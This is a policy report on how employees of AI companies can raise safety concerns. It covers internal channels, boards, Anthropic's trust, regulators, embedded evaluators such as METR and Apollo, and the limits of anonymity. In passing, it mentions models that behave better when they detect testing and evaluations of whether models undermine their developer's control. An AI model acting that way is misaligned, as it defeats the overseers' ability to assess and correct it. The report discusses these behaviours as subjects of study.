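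Sources disagree about how open Google is about its whistleblower policy. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune that Google's openness was an example of improvement. A few weeks later, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind among the companies that had not published their policies. They may be applying different standards, since AIWI does not give credit for fragments of a policy. AIWI also mentions a study of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three. That result is for Google's Dutch business, so it may be weak evidence about a DeepMind research team in London.

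Outsiders know little about how xAI's channel works beyond the promises in its safety framework. SB 53 may now require the company to run one. In January 2026, LawAI classed xAI as a frontier developer but not a large one, because its revenue was too low. But SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, and xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which should put it well over the threshold. Google and Meta are also well over the revenue threshold, so whether they need such a channel depends on how much computing power they have used to train a model.

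Microsoft appears in neither AIWI's table nor the institute's ratings. Shane Jones's 2024 letter to the company's board committee still gives the most detailed public account of Microsoft's channels.

The institute urged all three Chinese developers in its ratings, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. It found no clear reporting channel at Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. This finding is fairly reliable for Z.ai, which answered the institute's survey. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer it, and may have internal procedures that outsiders have not seen.

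### The White House accord

American developers may soon agree on some common rules for internal oversight. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The four-point agreement concentrates on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to check that its staff follow its own rules.

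In early December, the companies and the White House's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Board reviews and the standards for internal controls are due in January 2027 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

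It is not yet clear whether those standards will mention reporting channels. There is a good reason to include them, because the staff who run a company's tests could tell an auditor a lot about whether it skips any. A common standard could, for instance, set a deadline for answering safety concerns, which OpenAI's policy does not do. But the accord is not binding, so an employee whose company ignored the standard could not rely on it in court.

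## Can a report reach the board, a trust or a safety committee?

Most reports made inside a company end up with an executive, who is sometimes responsible for the problem. In the example of the missing biological test, the person who approved the launch may have known that nobody had run the test. A compliance officer could find that out but probably couldn't overrule that person. The board of directors could, because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them.

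Directors usually work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from papers that management has prepared. A report directly from staff is one of the few documents they see that no manager has edited. To use it, they need to be independent of the people it accuses and know enough about the technology to tell a serious fault from a misunderstanding. They also need their own staff or lawyers, who can check the facts without asking the accused person's subordinates, and enough power to act when executives resist. The importance of these last two became clear in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive and agreed to his return within a week.

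### What OpenAI's directors heard in 2023

A six-member nonprofit board then controlled OpenAI. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever sat on it with three members from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

That autumn, Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever described the memo in October 2025, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and said the outside directors had asked him for it. He sent it in a self-deleting email because he feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear if he heard of them.

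On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that two executives had told the directors in October 2023 that they did not trust Altman, and had sent documents to support this. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

A confidential report about the chief executive reached the board. But Sutskever was a director and Murati was one of the most senior people in the company, which gave them access to the board that an engineer would not have had.

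### The dismissal and the review

On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave staff and investors almost no warning and no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

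The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the cause was a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer.

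People draw different lessons from this. One is that the board never had real power. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not run a company whose staff were about to leave. If so, reporting a popular chief executive to the board is close to useless, however well the channel works.

Another interpretation is that the board had the power and used it badly. Sutskever conceded in his testimony that he had relied heavily on what Murati told him and had not checked some of it with the people involved. If the directors had hired lawyers to interview those people, they would have had either evidence to show the staff or a reason to stop.

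According to the review, safety was not the reason for Altman's dismissal. His defenders can also argue, on that basis, that the episode was a quarrel among leaders and is weak evidence of how a board would treat a report of a dangerous model. Toner's account weakens this argument, because a board can't oversee safety processes if it receives inaccurate information about them. A complaint about the chief executive's honesty can therefore be a safety concern even if it doesn't mention a model.

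The second reading seems the most useful, because a board can fix its procedures more easily than it can change its staff's loyalties. But better evidence might not have been enough, because employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure put that deal at risk.

A full inquiry would also have meant asking Altman to respond to the allegations, which would have warned him. Toner said the directors kept their plans secret because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. He might also have worked out from the screenshots who had supplied them. A board with its own lawyers can check a good deal before it approaches the accused, but at some point giving that person a fair chance to respond conflicts with keeping the source secret.

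The secrecy didn't last. The New York Times reported on Murati's role in March 2024, and the lawsuit later revealed the contents of Sutskever's memo. Even if a director promises not to reveal who sent a report, a court could later ask for it.

### OpenAI's committees

When OpenAI announced the review's findings, it also said it would create more board committees and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Altman was an original member of the Safety and Security Committee. He left in September 2024, when it became a committee of outside directors led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

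The committee can now veto safety-related decisions and belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, according to Fortune (2026). The Foundation is OpenAI's renamed nonprofit, which kept the right to appoint every director of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If the engineer's report about the missing test reached the committee, its members could presumably stop the launch, which a compliance officer could not do.

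Her report would normally reach that committee, or the board's Audit Committee, only if Compliance passed it on. OpenAI seems to have published no way for staff to write to either committee directly. An employee can still write to a director. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 sent their letter to the company's safety oversight groups, but only after they had lost their jobs.

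Some filtering is sensible, since part-time directors can't read every complaint about a launch. But it is a weakness when the complaint is about senior management, because senior management's own employees do the filtering. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors should help a little, though a launch may be long past by the time the next report is due.

The directors may also not be fully independent. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board too, so in supervising that board they are mostly supervising themselves. A critic interviewed by Fortune argued that the directors are "not really constrained any more" than those of 2023 were. He did not expect them to do anything reckless soon, but thought such arrangements have to work for decades, whoever holds the seats.

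### Anthropic's board

Anthropic's RSP gives staff a way to reach a director only when a report concerns the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer, in which case at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Staff can send any other report to either the officer or at least one executive who does not report to him.

The policy makes no such promise for a report about the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee with a concern about him could choose an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's line of command, but that executive might well answer to Amodei. This gap is odd because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An employee who thinks they both got it wrong would have a concern about both, but the promise covers only reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

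Anthropic also promises to update the board every quarter on all reports of possible non-compliance with the RSP, whether or not an investigation has confirmed them. It must tell the board promptly if a confirmed report involves a material safety risk. Including unconfirmed reports is good because directors can then notice if the company is dismissing an unusual number. But the company writes the updates, and the policy does not require it to show directors the original reports.

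It isn't clear how the board would act on a report about the company's most senior executives. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as a director. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, a committee on safety and risk helps oversee the security and safety of models. That committee would be a natural place to send such a report if its members are independent of management.

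Sharma, who works on AI standards, suggests requiring companies to tell the responsible board committee promptly when managers bypass a safeguard, and requiring anyone who authorises an exception to put the reasons in writing before the release. Under the notification rule, the committee would have been told about the missing test automatically, and the engineer would have needed to report it only if the executive had broken that rule too.

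### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above Anthropic's board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. It exists to keep Anthropic to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number of directors it could elect was to grow gradually. The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board.

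Directors chosen by the trust can lose their majority on Anthropic's board if one of their seats is vacant. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that these directors had become a majority, in a statement quoted by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. By October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules in force before the company's stock market listing, the chief executive could break a tie. If the board had split evenly over a report about him, he might have had the deciding vote, unless other rules on conflicts of interest prevented it.

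The trustees do not manage the company, so a report to them could not lead directly to the suspension of a model. They could replace directors who ignored it, or ask for an outside review of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, its published assessments of the dangers of its models. The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company's argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its model adds little to the risks other developers already create, so the trustees have something close to a veto in that case.

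Staff comments can reach the trustees indirectly. Anthropic collects staff feedback on each Risk Report and sends it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the trust. An employee who criticises the assessment therefore has some hope that a trustee will read her comments, but the two people she is criticising will see them first. The trustees receive the comments after the decision, except where the trust's approval is required.

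Anthropic also commits to briefing the trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards, but again the company chooses what goes into the briefings. Its published policy doesn't include a procedure for staff to write to the trustees, so a worried employee would have to approach one personally.

Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with these backgrounds may be well suited to judging whether executives have misled someone, but they would probably need technical advice to judge whether a test was too easy to expose a dangerous model.

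Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's structure formalizes something like what happened at OpenAI, where the staff's support for Altman mattered more than the directors' legal powers. That power could protect the company from a trust that acts rashly on a bad report, but it would also make it harder for the trustees to act on a good report about a founder most employees admire.

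### The proposal for a staff liaison

Critics of Anthropic's governance have proposed that an employee with expertise in AI safety report regularly to the trust, so that trustees get information that has not passed through the chief executive or the board. In the fullest version of the proposal, this liaison would be publicly named, own no Anthropic shares and be on the trust's payroll, so that the company could not dismiss her.

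There is no public sign that Anthropic has adopted the idea. The July 2026 version of its RSP lists governance commitments, including briefings for the trust and reports to the board, but does not mention a liaison. The trustees may have an informal arrangement with a staff member, but employees can't use it if they don't know about it.

A liaison would help most with concerns that are hard to turn into a formal complaint. Suppose several researchers think a model is behaving better in tests than it otherwise would because it has noticed it is being tested. Nobody has broken a rule, and the chief executive has heard the argument and disagrees. The liaison could explain the disagreement to the trustees and tell them which experiments might settle it. She could also combine what several people told her, which would make it harder to trace any part to one person.

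One objection is that the trust is meant to be a backstop, and trustees with their own source inside the company might start second-guessing technical decisions. Managers might respond by keeping the liaison out of meetings. Joshua Achiam predicted that safety staff who might go to the press would be shut out in the same way. The risk seems smaller here, since the trustees are part of Anthropic's structure and the information would stay private. But much would depend on the liaison's judgement. If she were close to the executives, or wrong about a technical question, the trustees might be no better informed than before.

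Employing her through the trust would protect her from dismissal, but she could still lose access. Anthropic would have to guarantee her right to attend meetings and read test results, much as it would for an embedded evaluator.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has two internal safety bodies. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council concentrates on extreme risks from very capable systems. According to the company's published descriptions, the chief operating officer and a vice-president chaired the first, and the co-founder Shane Legg led the second.

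These councils may be good places to take a technical disagreement, because their members understand the work. But they are part of management, so reporting to them does not bypass management. The company does not appear to have published a procedure for staff to write to either council, or explained who decides what the councils see. The board that can overrule DeepMind's leaders is that of its parent company, Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and the rest of Google's business.

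In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed an internal letter objecting to Google's contracts with military organisations. Their requests included a new governance body to prevent military use of DeepMind's technology. Three months later, Time reported that, according to four employees, the signatories had received no meaningful response. Their request for a new body suggests they did not expect the existing councils to solve the problem, though they may have wanted one only because the contracts belonged to another part of Google.

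### What a stock market listing adds

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, already requires one kind of direct route to directors. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, had warned of the problem in a letter to the company's chairman, Kenneth Lay, who was not a neutral recipient.

Section 301 of the Act requires a listed company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts, to have procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. The committee must also let employees submit concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters" confidentially and anonymously. An outside hotline often collects the reports, but the committee is responsible for making sure the system works.

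The Act also gives the committee much of what OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. Its members must be independent of management, and they can hire their own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. They can therefore investigate an anonymous complaint about the finance chief without asking the finance department for help.

This duty has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules because its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Controlled companies can skip some requirements, such as a majority of independent directors, but they still need an audit committee. At a newly listed company, one member of that committee must be independent at the start, most within 90 days and all within a year.

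An Anthropic accountant who thinks the company is hiding a loss therefore has a legal right to an anonymous route to directors. Sarbanes-Oxley does not give that right to an engineer who thinks the company skipped a biological test, because a safety test is not an accounting matter. Shane Jones's complaint about Microsoft's image generator would have fallen outside the duty for the same reason, although Microsoft has been listed for decades.

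A safety problem can occasionally become an accounting problem. If a model caused serious damage and the company left the likely cost of lawsuits out of its accounts, an employee could report the omission to the audit committee. If the company told investors it had completed a test when it hadn't, it might have committed securities fraud. A separate part of Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders, whether they tell a supervisor or a federal agency. An engineer should get legal advice before relying on this protection, because she would need reasonable grounds to think someone had misled investors, and evidence that the test was missing might not be enough.

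Anthropic's board could choose to remove the distinction by letting staff send safety reports through the same system to the safety and risk committee, and by giving that committee the same power to hire outside experts at the company's expense. Many listed companies already use one hotline for accounting complaints and other misconduct, so this would require little new infrastructure. Finding directors with the time and technical knowledge to handle the reports would be harder.

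## Where can staff report outside the company?

If executives and directors ignore an engineer's report about a missing biological test, the engineer can take it to someone outside the company. A government office may be able to punish the company, but usually only for breaking a law the office enforces. A charity can give advice but has no power to investigate. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so its staff can now talk to outsiders who already know its systems.

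### Government offices

| Recipient | Who may report | What it can do | Knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General's hotline | Anyone who knows of a possible violation of law | Refer the call to the responsible authority, or sue a developer for breaking SB 53 | Has announced that it is hiring an AI expert |
| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | Anyone with a professional link to a provider of general-purpose AI models | Demand documents, test models and seek fines under the EU's AI Act | Employs technical specialists |
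| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Any individual, in any country | Sue a company for misleading investors, and pay the person who reported it | Mainly financial expertise |
| British regulators on an official list | Workers, including many contractors | Depends on the regulator | None supervises AI models in general |

An engineer in California would probably start with the Attorney General, whose whistleblower hotline predates SB 53. If the company's published framework required the missing test, the Attorney General could sue. But if the company had followed its framework and she thought the model was dangerous anyway, LawAI sees no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from developers, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour either. SB 53 protects a safety researcher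 who reports a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken, but it gives nobody a clear duty to act on the report.

Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority" without specifying which agencies qualify or whether a member of Congress does. The question about Congress matters because people do write to its members, as Shane Jones did about Microsoft's image generator. LawAI adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI.

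Luskin also criticises SB 53 for doing little to protect the names of people who report to the state. The bill forbids the Attorney General from compromising a covered employee's confidentiality in a published report. The older law behind the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's name confidential during their initial review, but it doesn't specify what happens afterwards.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't give the number of respondents, and a unanimous answer is much more likely in a small sample. There seem to be no public figures on how many AI staff have used the hotline. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish yearly summaries of covered employees' reports, starting in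 2027.

The European Commission's AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. Users can attach documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so an engineer in San Francisco could report her American employer. Ganz and Koch suggest that US insiders might report to the AI Office if no American office has enough expertise.

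An employee of an American AI developer would take a legal risk by reporting to a European regulator. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but she might struggle to enforce that protection against an American company in an American court. California's SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but not reports to a European regulator. The AI Office's reporting tool is a safer choice for someone who works in the EU. The office does not appear to have published figures on the tool's use.

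The SEC has far more experience with whistleblowers. It received almost 25,000 tips from all industries in the 2024 financial year, although two people sent more than half of them. When a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. People who report through a lawyer can stay anonymous and still claim an award.

But the SEC enforces securities law, so the engineer would need evidence that her company had misled investors about its testing. The agency is better equipped to judge a company's statements to shareholders than the quality of a biological test. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements, which they said illegally discouraged people from talking to regulators. The SEC was well suited to handle that complaint because it enforces a rule against such agreements and did not have to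 assess a model.

British law protects a wide range of reports, but it is hard to find the right outside body to receive them. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London wouldn't have to show that more than 50 people might die. She qualifies for protection most easily by reporting to her employer or to a regulator on the government's list of "prescribed persons". The list includes the Information Commissioner, for data protection, and the Health and Safety Executive, for dangers arising from work, but neither supervises frontier models.

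The British government's AI Security Institute tests those models and would understand her report. But it has no regulatory powers and does not appear to be on the list. If she went there, she would probably have to meet stricter conditions to be protected, such as showing that she had already told her employer or had good reason to fear doing so.

### Proposals in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI staff across the United States who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They would not have to identify a broken law or show that the danger met SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors as well as employees.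 A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. When Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the three proposals on 20 August 2026, none was law, and they thought the protections were most likely to reach a vote through the defence bill. Congress usually finishes that bill in December, so anyone relying on the amendment would need to check whether it is in the final text.

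### Third Opinion

An engineer who isn't sure whether a missing test matters may want advice before she tells any authority. She can get it through Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI. She asks her question anonymously on a secure platform, without revealing confidential information, and she and AIWI choose independent experts to answer it. For example, she might ask, without identifying the model or the test, whether good results from an earlier version are enough to show that a new version is safe.

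The answer could save her from reporting a misunderstanding. It might also help her show that she had reasonable cause for her belief, which she would need for protection under SB 53. But the experts can consider only what she tells them. If she can't mention that the new version was trained on very different data, they may wrongly reassure her. She also can't safely ask some questions, because describing a model's unusual behaviour could reveal which model it is.

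Third Opinion gives advice but is not a reporting channel, because its experts have no duty to deal with the problem. AIWI also offers grants for legal defence. Another nonprofit, Psst, provides a digital safe for storing information.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with six METR staff who work inside the company as evaluators. Embedded evaluators like these can see much more than outside evaluators, who usually have limited access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace.

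For the engineer, METR has an advantage over any of the government offices because its staff understand the tests and may be able to look up the results themselves. They also don't work for the executive who approved the launch. They can't order Anthropic to suspend a model, but they can tell the public what they found.

OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work differs a good deal:

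- A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

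None of these assignments clearly includes biological testing. An assessor could perhaps pass the engineer's concern to someone else, but might not have access to the records needed to confirm it.

### Can an evaluator protect a source?

OpenAI staff can't rely on an evaluator to keep their approach secret. The company has approved certain employees to speak to Apollo Research. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company would therefore probably learn who an unapproved employee was before she had explained what was wrong. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, but such a request would also bring the employee to the company's attention.

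Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These terms are reasonable because an employee may be mistaken and a published error could be hard to correct. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that nobody ran a test, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked, and may quickly guess who if only four people knew about the test.

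Independent proof is better for the source. The engineer could tell Apollo which record to look at, and Apollo could report the blank entry without mentioning her. This works only if OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo that record. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo cannot prove itself, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Access to Slack would let assessors find some problems without anyone reporting them, although many employees would understandably dislike having outsiders read their conversations.

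Anthropic's arrangement looks better for sources because the company invites staff to talk to METR. But there appears to be no public promise that METR will keep an employee's name from the company, and METR's staff work on Anthropic's equipment. Someone who needs secrecy should ask METR what it can keep private, and what Anthropic can see, before sending a message at work.

Staff also need to know what they may share. Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI was about his contacts with the evaluator METR. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he and the two colleagues dismissed with him had all been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. ABC News reported that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust". A general invitation to talk to evaluators would not have settled the dispute, but written rules about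 which documents and topics staff may discuss might have done so.

### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October, older terms let the company block publication or redact anything, but it did neither. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can still require some redactions but cannot stop the embedded team from publishing, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

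Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

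The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained few new secrets. The November assessment drew on much wider access, which gave the company more to remove. With better access, evaluators can support their conclusions better, but readers may have to take more of those conclusions on trust.

Transluce faces a different restriction at OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. This is a serious gap because the public depends most on insiders for information about internal use.

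Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disagreements about access or redactions directly to that committee. Ordinary staff have no published way to write to the committee, so an evaluator could become a route to the board for staff concerns that fall within its assignment.

### Are the evaluators independent?

The harshest criticism of METR came in September, before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It takes no cash from the companies for its services but accepts free use of their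 models, which can be worth a lot of money. It has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. This connection does not show that anyone influenced METR's conclusions. METR has published findings that could encourage regulation of its host. According to NPR, METR's November assessment prompted calls for new rules and concern about how close AI companies were to automating their own research.

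Gyges's point about METR's authority seems stronger. Anthropic could end its voluntary arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government examiner. An evaluator that wants to keep its access may hesitate to fight over one employee's complaint. The social ties could also matter to that employee, who might be reporting her manager's mistake to one of the manager's friends.

Criticism of OpenAI's programme has focused mostly on access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can vet each person Transluce sends, though Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that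 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Should staff report inside the company first?

Speed is a good reason to report inside the company first. A manager who learns in the morning that nobody ran a test could have the model suspended by the afternoon, while a regulator would first have to find out what the model is and whether any law applies. Colleagues also know the context, so if the test results are in another file, one of them can show them to the engineer before she accuses anyone.

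Supporters of internal reporting also cite the SEC's programme, where about three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the problem inside their company. This shows that people can report internally first and still make a successful report to a regulator. It is weaker evidence that internal channels work, because the figure includes only people who eventually went to the SEC and leaves out those whose companies fixed the problem.

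The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. The Center warns, in a passage quoted by AIWI, that such lawyers are "not obligated to report those complaints to the government" and must act in the company's interest. An employee who confides in one may think she is getting legal advice, but the lawyer works for the company, which would be the other side in any later dispute. The warning applies most clearly to channels run by a legal department, and less clearly to OpenAI's channel, which its Compliance team manages.

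People who favour going outside first also cite the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. The court held that the retaliation protections of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, did not cover Paul Somers because he had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC before he lost his job. Staff of listed companies who report only internally can still use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it gives them much less time to file a complaint and offers less compensation.

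The ruling matters to someone who thinks her company has deceived investors, but much less to the engineer with the missing test, because California's whistleblower protections also cover internal reports.

AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. To judge the risk of reporting internally, an employee would need to know what share of internal reports lead to retaliation, which this figure does not measure.

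Suppose 1,000 people report problems in a year, 950 to their own company and 50 to a regulator. If companies retaliate against 10% of each group, internal reporters will account for 95 of the 100 cases, although both groups faced the same risk. If the rate is 10% for internal reporters but 20% for people who went to a regulator, there will be 95 cases in the first group and ten in the second. Internal reporters will still account for just over 90% of the total, even though their risk was half as high.

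To compare the risks, researchers would need to count the people in each group who suffered no retaliation. This is very difficult because concerns that managers resolve informally rarely leave a record. Legal cases also leave out people who never sued, including many whose punishment was too subtle to prove.

The best place to report depends on the concern. A near-miss or a disagreement about risk should usually go to people inside the company, because they can fix the fault or change the decision and few outsiders can. An employee who suspects senior executives of breaking the law has more reason to see an independent lawyer first and to consider telling a regulator before the company or at the same time. If she tells only the company, the executives may learn of the report before anyone outside can protect her or secure the evidence.

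An employee who reports internally first can also set a date for reporting outside the company. If she reports to the SEC within 120 days of her internal report, the SEC uses the earlier date when considering her for an award. For AI staff, the monthly updates under SB 53 could similarly serve as dates for deciding whether to report outside. LawAI notes that an employee who finds the company's response insufficient can follow up, outside the company if necessary.

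## Can a reporter stay anonymous when only a few people know the fact?

An engineer who reports the missing biological test without giving her name still has to describe what she knows. If her manager reads the description, he may be able to work out who could have written it. Leaving out her name protects her only if many people could have written the report.

### The anonymity set

An anonymity set is the group of people who could have written a report, as far as its reader knows. Suppose six people know that nobody ran the test. If the manager knew nothing else about them, he would think each had a one in six chance of being the reporter.

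But the engineer has already asked him about the test, and he told her the launch date could not move, so he thinks she is five times as likely to report it as each of the others. If she has a weight of 5 and the other five people have a weight of 1 each, the weights add up to 10, and the suspicion on her is 5/10, or 50%. If 60 people know, the weights add up to 64, and the suspicion on her falls to 5/64, or about 8%.

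When only a few people know a fact, managers may suspect the most outspoken of them of reporting it, even if a quieter colleague did. She may then stop getting invited to meetings. OpenAI defines retaliation as action against someone for using its reporting policy, or action intended to discourage people from raising concerns. A wrongly suspected employee hasn't used the policy, so she would have to rely on the part about discouraging concerns.

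### Logs, meetings and timing

The company's records can narrow down who made the report. An access log shows who opened the test folder, and a calendar shows who attended the meeting where somebody mentioned the gap. If the report arrives the same evening, the manager will look first at the people who were in the room. OpenAI's security team reportedly used access records and a version of ChatGPT to help trace press leaks.

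Some clues rule people out and others change the weights. The table assumes that the clues are independent of one another:

| What the manager knows | Suspicion on her if six people know | Suspicion on her if 60 people know |
|---|---|---|
| She objected earlier | 50% | 8% |
| She objected, and access logs clear three of the others | 71% | 8% |
| She objected, and the writing is three times as likely to be hers as any other person's | 75% | 20% |
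| All of these | 88% | 21% |

TIME reports that companies and governments now install monitoring software on staff phones and computers, use AI to look for unusual behaviour, and restrict information to fewer people. Restricting information is a sensible defence against spies, and AI developers have good reason to do it. But it also means that a reporter will more often be one of six people who knew a fact, rather than one of 60.

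### Language models that recognise authors

Until recently, the engineer could have assumed nobody would recognise her from a few plain paragraphs. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single unsigned text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no samples of anyone's writing and, in the main tests, no list of candidates.

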